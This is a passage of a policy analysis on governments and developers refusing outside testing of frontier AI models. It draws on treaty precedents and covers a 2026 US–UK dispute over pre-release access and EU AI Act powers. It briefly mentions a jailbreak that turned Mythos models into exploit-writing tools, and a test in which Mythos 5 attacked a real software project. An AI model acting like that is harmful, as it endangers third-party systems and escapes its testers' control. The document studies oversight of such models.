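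France's refusal to give Djibouti the file remained valid even though France failed to explain it. The International Court of Justice treated the right to refuse and the duty to give reasons as separate, and it did not order France to hand over the file. According to the Court's press release, *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), the finding that France had broken the treaty was itself the remedy. A duty to give reasons is easy to ignore when breaching it brings no further penalty, so anyone drafting a testing agreement might prefer a rule that an unexplained refusal lapses after, say, 30 days.

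Djibouti also made three arguments that governments might try in disputes over AI testing. First, it argued that France should carry out its request because it had always carried out French ones. The Court answered that each request had to be assessed separately and that the treaty did not make one country's help conditional on the other's. Second, Djibouti relied on a 1977 treaty of friendship and cooperation. The Court held that this could affect the interpretation of the 1986 treaty, but could not remove a right to refuse that the later treaty expressly gave. Third, Djibouti produced a letter in which a senior French official said he had asked for "all steps to be taken" to send the file by the end of February 2005. The Court found no promise in the letter, partly because the official had no power to release the file. A minister who speaks in favour of sharing a company's model is in a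 similar position.

### How far the rulings apply to AI testing

Neither ruling gives anyone a right to test a model. The WTO panel could judge Russia because WTO members have accepted a system for settling disputes, and the International Court of Justice could judge France because France agreed to let it hear Djibouti's claims. Most AI testing arrangements have no such body, and a state that never promised access can refuse without needing a security exception.

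The facts are also harder to check. The panel could confirm from UN resolutions that Russia and Ukraine were in conflict, but the public has no comparable source for checking a government's claim that its newest model can find flaws in military software. Other governments may have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the developer is about to release the model, who already has access to it, and what the refusing government lets its allies see.

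As in trade law, a government can reasonably ask others to accept its view of how much risk it will tolerate, but not every factual claim behind that view. The panel's demand for a more specific explanation as the danger becomes less obvious also makes sense outside trade law. If two close allies disagree about a test, a state that cites only "national security" explains very little. It would explain much more, without revealing a secret, by saying that the other state's institute stores test logs on a system that doesn't meet its standard for classified data.

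Governments that wanted more could write these duties into their agreements. For example, a memorandum between two testing institutes could require a named office to give a short written reason for any refusal, even if no court would enforce the requirement.

### The biological weapons protocol, 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. From 1995 its members, meeting as the Ad Hoc Group, negotiated a protocol to add one. On 25 July 2001, a few months before the deadline, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the draft.

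Mahley gave two main reasons for rejecting the draft protocol. According to the State Department's text, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". The Arms Control Association, an American research group, reported that the United States was "unable to support the current text, even with changes" and would not endorse more negotiations.

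The two reasons can both be true. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use very similar equipment, and a cheat who knows that inspectors are coming can clean a tank before they arrive. Inspectors might then learn a lot about an honest company's production methods without finding a violation anywhere. Trial inspections would be the best evidence. Inspectors could visit several sites, some with planted signs of a weapons programme. If they kept missing the signs and learning trade secrets, the American position would be very strong.

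Critics thought the United States was asking too much of the protocol. Two weeks earlier, Mahley had testified to a U.S. House subcommittee alongside James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador. Leonard acknowledged the draft's imperfections but said that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by completing it, according to the State Department's introduction to Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). So the two men disagreed mainly about whether to judge the draft against the aim of verifying compliance, as Mahley did, or against having no protocol, as Leonard did.

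Rissanen objected in *United States Rejects Protocol* (2001) to what she called a "double rejection" of the text and of further negotiation. Canada and South Africa expressed regret, and Cuba's ambassador complained of American unilateralism, according to *US Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Accord* (2001), a news report reposted by Islamweb. The Geneva session ended on 18 August without even an agreed final report (Rissanen, *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, 2001).

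The refusal did serious damage because the group worked by consensus, and more than six years of negotiation came to nothing. It's less clear that the United States was at fault. It had promised only to negotiate a protocol, and it explained its refusal publicly and in some detail, which is more than France did for Djibouti. It also remained bound by the ban. The talks might have failed anyway, since other governments were withholding their agreement until they got what they wanted. Rejecting the draft was non-cooperation on the scale used here.

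The refusal to keep talking is harder to defend. "Even with changes" meant that no amendment to the draft could satisfy the United States. That might have been true, but it's a much stronger claim than that the draft was bad, and it left the other governments with nothing to offer. A state that rejects a whole approach to verification should at least be able to describe one it would accept.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

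The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and in force since 1997, handles secrets differently. Any member that suspects a violation may request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, though the treaty's executive council can vote to stop the inspection under a rule described in a later section. The state does have a right to "managed access", which lets inspectors answer the agreed question without seeing unrelated secrets.

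Under the treaty's verification annex, the inspectors and the host state negotiate how far the team may go into each part of the site. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances on the treaty's lists, so that the team doesn't learn what else the factory makes. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

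A host that uses these rights to give less than full access, even to protect a legitimate secret, must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in some other way. If it covers a machine, for example, it might lift part of the cover to show that the machine isn't connected to any chemical tank. It may not use its right to protect secrets to hide a violation.

Under managed access, a guilty state can cover things too, so inspectors may leave with a suspicion they can't confirm. But they can report what the host kept from them and what it offered instead, and other governments can draw conclusions from that. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so most of the experience with the procedure comes from exercises.

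The United States had accepted these rules for chemical weapons four years before it rejected the biological protocol, which also provided for managed access. The two decisions may be consistent, because managed access works best when inspectors have a narrow question with a recognisable answer. A chemical test can often show whether a sample contains a listed nerve agent, but a biological laboratory may have a legitimate reason to hold a dangerous pathogen.

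### Where AI is different

Private ownership distinguishes AI models from chemical plants less than it seems to, because most chemical plants are private too. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention passed national laws that require companies to admit inspectors, and a government could do the same for AI developers. Until it does, it may be unable to promise access to a model it doesn't own. It can then fairly refuse on the grounds that the company won't agree, but only while it has good reasons not to legislate.

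Someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, which is much more than an inspector learns about a factory by glimpsing a covered machine. The developer, and perhaps its government, can therefore lose everything the arrangement was supposed to protect through a single failure. This makes security objections to handing over weights much stronger than similar objections in chemical inspections, but it doesn't strengthen objections to tests that leave the weights where they are.

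Models are also easy to swap. A developer could show inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses, whereas a government can't replace a chemical plant overnight. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss how rival states such as the United States and China might evaluate each other's models. The evaluators would have to know that they had the right model, both sides would have to keep their secrets, and the tests would have to measure what they were meant to.

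They suggest a technical version of managed access that uses a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a computer chip that could run only code both sides had approved. It would hide the developer's weights from the inspectors and the inspectors' test questions from the developer. The inspectors could also detect a swapped model by checking that the weights in the test matched those in everyday use.

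Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state, and that the science of evaluation is still immature. Most of the verification methods they review would need years of development. A government could therefore truthfully have said in 2024 that the technology wasn't ready for testing between rivals. That doesn't justify refusing all verification. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and inspectors can already visit data centres and interview staff. The warning about state attackers also matters much less between allies, who have other reasons not to attack each other's chips.

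The mixture of commercial and military uses causes a problem that managed access was not designed to solve. Chemical weapons inspectors check whether a site has a banned weapon, and an innocent state is happy for everyone to know the answer. There is no agreed list of banned abilities for AI models. The skill that lets a model repair flaws in a company's software can also help an army exploit them, so an innocent state may want to keep even the inspectors' findings secret. If inspectors report that a model can break into a certain kind of power station, they reveal something about the military strength of the country that controls the model, and perhaps about the weakness of countries with such power stations.

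The chemical rules suggest a partial solution. They let a host state limit analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. Governments could similarly agree on a threshold and let inspectors report only whether a model crosses it, keeping the detailed scores on the host's premises. This wouldn't satisfy a government that wants to hide that it has a dangerous model, because a report that the model crossed the threshold would reveal it. But a government that rejected even this limited report could no longer say that it was only protecting the details.

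## A worked case: the United States holds models back from British testers, 2026

In April 2026 Britain's arrangement with the developers worked about as well as its supporters could have hoped. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to a small group of companies instead of the public. UK AISI published its test results within six days, according to *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026). Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Two days after the results came out, ministers used them in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) to warn companies that attacks would no longer require rare expertise.

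In September Anthropic launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and the institute didn't get access to it. Any judgment about who was responsible has to start with what the American government had been doing since June.

### American controls, June to August

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the federal government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order made the process voluntary and ruled out turning it into a "licensing regime", according to the University of Georgia's repost of *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation, CBS News reported.

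Within days, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office later made the request about Britain. CAISI continued testing internally, but of the two institutes, only UK AISI now regularly published its findings.

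On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter containing a binding export control directive. It barred foreigners anywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using Mythos 5 or its more widely sold sister model, Fable 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The authorities had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the models' safeguards, that let users employ the models to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports.

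Four days later a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive hadn't prevented the British tests of those models, because they had already happened.

Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" on 26 June and lifted the directive on 30 June. Fable 5 could then go back on general sale, but Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations, according to the summary of Anthropic's announcement in Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised recurring "flip-flopping". At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from other countries'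 safety institutes asked for earlier access to relevant American information before the United States did anything similar again, according to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

Meanwhile, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one anonymous source, called it the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI executives told reporters that the voluntary framework promised in the June order didn't exist yet.

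The framework arrived at the end of July. On 4 August officials briefed a handful of companies on it and said they wouldn't publish it, although they planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. People in the industry worried that companies outside the room wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The review would cover closed models but not open-weight ones. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes this to three people who described a private meeting on condition of anonymity.

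Officials also began to approve the lists of organisations that received early access to the most powerful models, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the White House described participation as voluntary and that CNBC's sources disagreed. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes an administration official as maintaining that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

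### The dispute over the documents

Protect Democracy Project, an American nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It wanted to know what the framework required, who took part and what law authorised it. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) dates the group's lawsuit against four federal bodies to 1 September. The White House replied that some tests might involve classified information. A spokesperson added that "just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

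In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost no information in them. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records. The two sides had reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

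The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which is the most useful public document in the case. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and claimed that the law exempted every page from disclosure. One record is the framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

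Those 28 messages, from government files, confirm that officials were telling developers which organisations they had cleared for early access. Previously, the evidence for this had come from anonymous sources. Officials were still doing so on 17 September, more than two weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The index doesn't show whether UK AISI was on any list, or whether a developer could give a model to an organisation that wasn't.

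Some of the government's reasons for secrecy are stronger than others. The messages contain confidential customer lists, which is a specific commercial reason to withhold the names. For the framework, the letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's September remark, which suggested that at least some of the material was unclassified, or with the government's earlier briefings to several companies on the contents. A few paragraphs may describe secret tests, but the letter says that no part of any record can be separated out and released, so the public can't check whether the framework requires American officials to finish their review before an ally starts its own.

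### Mythos 5.1 and the request about Britain

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It was available only to approved members of Project Glasswing, the group of organisations Anthropic had formed around the original Mythos to find and repair vulnerable software. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the American government to widen access "as quickly as possible".

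The following week the Financial Times reported that UK AISI hadn't tested the model before launch, though comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The lack of UK testing was a striking change from June, but the claim overlooks Claude 3, which the institute reportedly didn't test in 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google gave it only after release in 2025.

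Some in Whitehall suspected that Anthropic had withheld the model at Washington's request, but nobody had confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the same article. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then wrote to a parliamentary committee, acknowledging that the institute did not have the model. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to it, The Indian Express reports. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

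The EU was worse off. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks and about three months after the June directive. It didn't have Mythos 5.1 either. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* describes the EU as largely absent from the spring discussions about the first Mythos. Britain had therefore lost a privilege that the rest of Europe never had, rather than being singled out.

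On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Its sources were one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official, according to the Greek account in Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*. The official said Washington wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

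Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro took the request to mean that UK AISI would miss these too, and described the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Mythos 5.1 is the only model the public evidence clearly shows it missed.

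### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on the weekend of 10–11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain. In a speech on Monday 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had worked with the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. According to NDTV Profit, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying.

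Narayan also announced that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This is weak evidence of a reversal, because Google makes Gemini and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't name the other models, and he spoke of access to Mythos-class models mostly in the future tense. He was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test new models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

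On 23 October Anthropic and UK AISI published a joint review of an incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. The review is another sign that their relationship had survived, but it concerned the older model, so it doesn't show whether or when the institute received Mythos 5.1.

A House of Commons committee called for legislation rather than reliance on goodwill, and listed the lack of statutory power to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A British law might make a reluctant company provide access. But if the American government objected, the company could face opposite instructions from the two governments.

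### How much of this is certain

Reports of the episode use "request", "policy" and "ban" almost interchangeably. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, for example, says that Washington reversed a ban and, in the next sentence, that it had asked companies to withhold their models. The difference matters a lot when assigning blame, so it helps to separate claims based on documents from those based on unnamed sources.

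| Claim | Best public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Washington barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June | The Commerce Department's letter | Certain |
| Officials identified which partners could have models early | The government's own index of withheld records | Very firm, but the names and terms are secret |
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch | The institute's letter and Anthropic's announcement | Very firm |
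| The cyber director's office asked both companies to hold models back | Two anonymous sources, then an unnamed British official | Probable |
| The request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 | Timing, and Anthropic's reference to coordinating with the government | Likely, but unproven |
| OpenAI held back a model from UK AISI | No direct evidence | Unknown |
| Washington dropped the request | Press reports and the British minister's speech | Probable |

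The claim about Anthropic's motive is the most open to challenge. Politico wrote that the company appeared to have accepted the request, which is a reporter's inference. If officials asked only in mid-September, after the launch, then Anthropic left UK AISI out on 1 September for some other reason. An obvious possibility is that Mythos 5 was already limited to approved American organisations.

### Anthropic's part

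Nothing public shows that Anthropic broke a promise. Its 2024 memorandum was with the American institute, and the wording of its arrangements with UK AISI isn't known. It withheld its own model and didn't interfere with anyone else's tests. It also seems to have treated foreign organisations consistently, since ENISA didn't get Mythos 5.1 either, and the distinction between American and foreign organisations matched the US government's earlier restrictions on Mythos 5.

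Anthropic did worse at explaining itself. Bloomberg reported that the company gave UK AISI no explanation, while de Zoete's letter says that it made clear nobody outside the United States had the model. Both can be true, because the company could have told the institute that everyone abroad was excluded without telling it why. There is no public sign that Anthropic offered a substitute, such as letting British staff run their tests at its US offices, or asked the government for permission to offer one, though it may well have done both in private.

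On the scale used here, Anthropic's conduct was non-cooperation at most. The institute lost an important test, but the company doesn't appear to have been at fault. Its likely reason, a request from the White House, was also a good one. In June a letter from the government had led Anthropic to shut down its two best models for every customer worldwide, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, so it had to take the request seriously.

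If the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the models back, Anthropic could have told the institute so plainly, with little downside. British ministers would then have known in the first week of September whom to lobby. If US officials had asked Anthropic to keep the request quiet, those officials deserve the criticism.

### OpenAI's part

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to UK AISI before releasing it, the same week Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. It had also submitted Astra to the American review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called that process "productive". He told Axios that working closely with institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important. OpenAI declined to comment on the request about Britain.

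There is therefore no established refusal by OpenAI to classify. Someone may have asked it to withhold its next models, but no one has shown that it agreed. It complied with the June request about GPT-5.6, which makes compliance in September plausible. Still, a headline saying that both companies shut out the British testers goes beyond the evidence about OpenAI.

Astra also helps in judging the other parties, because it shows that a powerful model could go through both an American review and a British test in the same few weeks before launch.

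### The case for an American first look

There is a better argument for the American position than the one the senior official gave. A model that can find thousands of flaws in widely used software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet repaired them. In ordinary software security, the people who can fix a problem hear about it first. By the same logic, a government might want its own hospitals, banks and power companies to use a new model defensively for a few weeks before anyone abroad gets it, even an ally.

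The home state also has responsibilities that other states don't. If someone steals a model from an American company, or if it escapes during a test, people will blame the American government for allowing it. Each additional tester adds accounts, staff and computers that an attacker could target. The governments at Bletchley also accepted that each had a role in seeing that models developed in its own country were tested, and these models were developed in the United States.

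There was also a political argument for holding the models back. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The British institute depends on early access to American models, and its government wants to use it to promote global rules. To someone who sees AI as a security asset, the institute can look like a way to govern American technology from abroad. Prime Minister Andy Burnham argued at the United Nations that same week for a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reports. An American official who agreed with Trump might not see why American companies should supply the evidence for such regulation.

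The last argument isn't about security, and a government that relies on it should say so. The same goes for a complaint by the lawyer Preston Byrne, who suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it were less keen on regulating online speech. Someone can agree with him about speech and still see no connection to testing whether a model can break into a computer network.

### The case that it disabled a working regime

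In April, early British testing of Mythos Preview had given the public an independent measurement of the model's abilities, and businesses a warning from the government, within about a week of the announcement. The American first look couldn't replace that, because companies didn't have to say whether they had taken part, the administration didn't have to publish any results, and CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments. When British testers couldn't examine a model, everyone outside the American government and the company lost the chance to read an independent report on it.

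Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, putting the American review first delayed the stronger team. The two institutes had also found different kinds of flaws in the same OpenAI products in 2025, so there is little reason to think an American review alone would have caught everything.

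The stated reason doesn't fit well with the access Britain lost. The June order gives the government up to 30 days for a first look before release, so that look should normally be over by launch day. Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September and American organisations began using it, but more than three weeks later UK AISI still didn't have it. The need to repair American systems might explain the extra time, but then officials needed to say how long the repairs would take, and why a few British government testers using a model hosted by Anthropic endangered those systems more than the many employees of American companies who already had it.

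The official's claim that this was the policy for "every new frontier model" is also hard to accept as it stands. UK AISI had access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release, and later to Astra. Perhaps the policy was only that Americans go first, which would be compatible with Astra but wouldn't explain the exclusion from Mythos 5.1. The domestic review also doesn't cover open-weight models, even though testing them before release is more valuable because a developer can't recall them afterward.

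Less restrictive measures could have protected most of what officials said they cared about. They could have let UK AISI test on Anthropic's premises, asked it to keep its findings confidential until American companies had repaired the worst flaws, or given it the model a week after their own testers got it. In July, the delegates in Seoul had asked only for earlier information, and the confusion in Whitehall in September suggests that Britain didn't get even that.

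### A verdict on the American government

If Politico's report is right, the American government interfered in arrangements between two companies and a foreign institute, which counts as fault on this scale even though it probably broke no law or promise. It is harder to judge whether the damage was serious. The institute is known to have missed only one model, it was already familiar with that model's predecessor, and Britain said within weeks that it had regained access. But the regime is meant to examine the most capable models before people start using them. Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and later access cannot make up for a missed pre-launch test.

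That loss seems serious enough to make the conduct apparent obstruction, if the request kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The reasons given don't justify the conduct. Securing American systems was a legitimate aim, but officials didn't explain how British testing threatened it, less restrictive arrangements were available, and the hold had no published end date. So the best reading of the evidence is that the United States obstructed British testing, briefly and to a limited extent.

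Someone who thinks one missed test isn't serious damage could reasonably call this non-cooperation and nothing worse. Someone with access to the framework or the intelligence behind it might go further and find the request justified. The reversal counts slightly against that because, according to public accounts, it followed lobbying and a royal summit, and nobody has said that a security problem had been solved. But Britain may have given private assurances about its security, or the Americans may have finished their review.

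### If the facts were different

The verdicts depend heavily on three facts that are still uncertain: how long the US government meant the hold to last, how much choice the companies had, and whether the government caused the decision about Mythos 5.1.

| If the truth was | Anthropic | American government |
|---|---|---|
| A hold of a few days that left time for British tests before launch | Abstention | Non-cooperation |
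| A binding order | No refusal of its own | Apparent obstruction, with the same test of its reasons |
| Anthropic's own choice | Non-cooperation, or apparent obstruction if it had promised access | No part in the loss of Mythos 5.1 |

The verdict on Washington would change most if the models were only delayed briefly. American officials would still have intervened, but the institute could have done its work, and few people would object to a host country going first by a week. The delay can't have been brief for Mythos 5.1, which the institute still didn't have after launch, but it could have been for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September.

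An order would clear Anthropic entirely, because a company can't be expected to break its own country's export law for a voluntary test abroad. It would reflect worse on the government in one way, since an order leaves the developer no room to refuse. But an order would also have been easier to deal with. The June directive named the models and people it covered, and its end was announced in a letter. With a private request, the British had to work out from newspapers whether there was anything to appeal against, and the companies couldn't be sure what would happen if they refused.

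If Anthropic had acted alone, its mention of coordinating with the government would look like an excuse, and it would have to explain why it could trust American testers with the model but not British ones, who had tested the previous version in June. Even then, it would be free to refuse unless its arrangements with UK AISI promised early access. If they did, the case against it would be much stronger, because it would have broken a promise without giving a reason to which the test of reasons could be applied. The British government could settle whether early access was promised by publishing the arrangements with sensitive details removed.

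## What regulators can do when a developer refuses

When UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the British government could only ask and lobby, because no British law gave its testers a right to the model. Regulators elsewhere can do more. Their mildest responses do some damage to a developer's reputation or sales but let it keep refusing, while the strongest make the refusal illegal. Much of the evidence comes from Brussels because the European Union has the fullest set of powers.

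### Publicity and government contracts

The easiest response is to tell the public which developers have cooperated and which haven't. In May 2026 the European Commission wanted to examine new models that were good at hacking, but it couldn't yet demand access to them. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. At a press briefing, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier contrasted this with four or five meetings with Anthropic that had produced no such offer, as CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model* (2026) reports.

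A journalist then asked whether the Commission had requested access to Anthropic's Mythos, and Regnier avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. That weakened the criticism a good deal, because if the Commission hadn't asked for access, Anthropic hadn't refused it.

The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 four months later. Publicity may have helped, as may the easing of American export controls in June or the EU's new powers in August. Publicity had a clearer effect on Google in 2025, when the company identified the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro after 60 parliamentarians accused it of breaking its word. However, a developer can name its testers much more easily than it can hand over a model.

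A government can also decline to buy from developers that refuse testing. Since 2011, the American government's FedRAMP programme has generally required companies to get an independent security assessment before selling cloud services to federal agencies. A similar condition for AI could require testing by a named institute before each release.

The developer would stay free to refuse and would lose only the contract, so the government would need little new power over private companies. The effect would depend on how much the developer sells to governments. One that earns 2% of its revenue from them might accept the loss, but one competing for large defence contracts probably wouldn't. If the developer refuses, the government may have to use a worse model. The idea is promising, but there is little public evidence that such conditions have led developers to give testers access to an unreleased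 model.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 53, they must document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 55, developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Act gives little detail on how to fulfil them.

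The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills that gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then concentrates on checking whether the company follows the code. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

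The safety chapter matters most for shared evaluation because it goes further than the Act. The Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models but lets them do it themselves. Developers who sign the code also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

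The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories to the code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI, accepted only the safety and security chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek is on the list.

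Meta announced its refusal in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond what the Act required, and would hold back the development of advanced AI in Europe.

Kaplan had some basis for saying that the code goes beyond the Act, as its commitment to outside evaluation shows. But he didn't say which measures Meta objected to, so the Commission couldn't easily have changed them to get Meta to sign. Meta could also have signed only the chapters it accepted, as xAI did. Kaplan didn't explain in his brief statement why Meta rejected the safety chapter in particular.

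Still, Meta had promised nothing, and the other companies could go ahead without it, so its refusal to sign was abstention on the scale used here. It would be at fault if it broke the Act itself.

A company that doesn't sign the code has to show by "other adequate means" that it complies. It must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, which measures it has taken. The Commission also expects it to explain why those measures are enough, for example with a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright. The Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

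When a company refuses to join a voluntary scheme, usually nobody examines its models. But a company that refuses the EU's code keeps all its legal duties and probably has to answer more questions about them. The Commission can still examine its practices, which greatly weakens the company's de facto veto.

The Commission's explanation for the extra requests is reasonable as long as they fill gaps in its knowledge. If a non-signatory hands over a complete gap analysis and the requests keep coming at the same rate, there is a much stronger case that they punish the company for declining something voluntary.

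### Compulsory information and access

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses to cooperate can expect a request for information first. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. It must state the request's purpose, the information it wants and a deadline. A developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

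The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can do this if the information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may use outside experts. The Commission can demand access through an API, which lets another program send the model questions, or through other technical means, including the source code.

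CMS reported that the draft detailed rules extended this to model weights. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) asked, on behalf of technology companies, for stronger rights of defence and better protection of the models' security. The final regulation took effect on 10 August 2026. It covers the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

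*Article 93* lets the European Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. A developer could try to avoid such an order by refusing access and so preventing the evaluation. But the Commission could fine it for the refusal without proving that the model was dangerous. It could also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, which Article 93 allows without an earlier evaluation.

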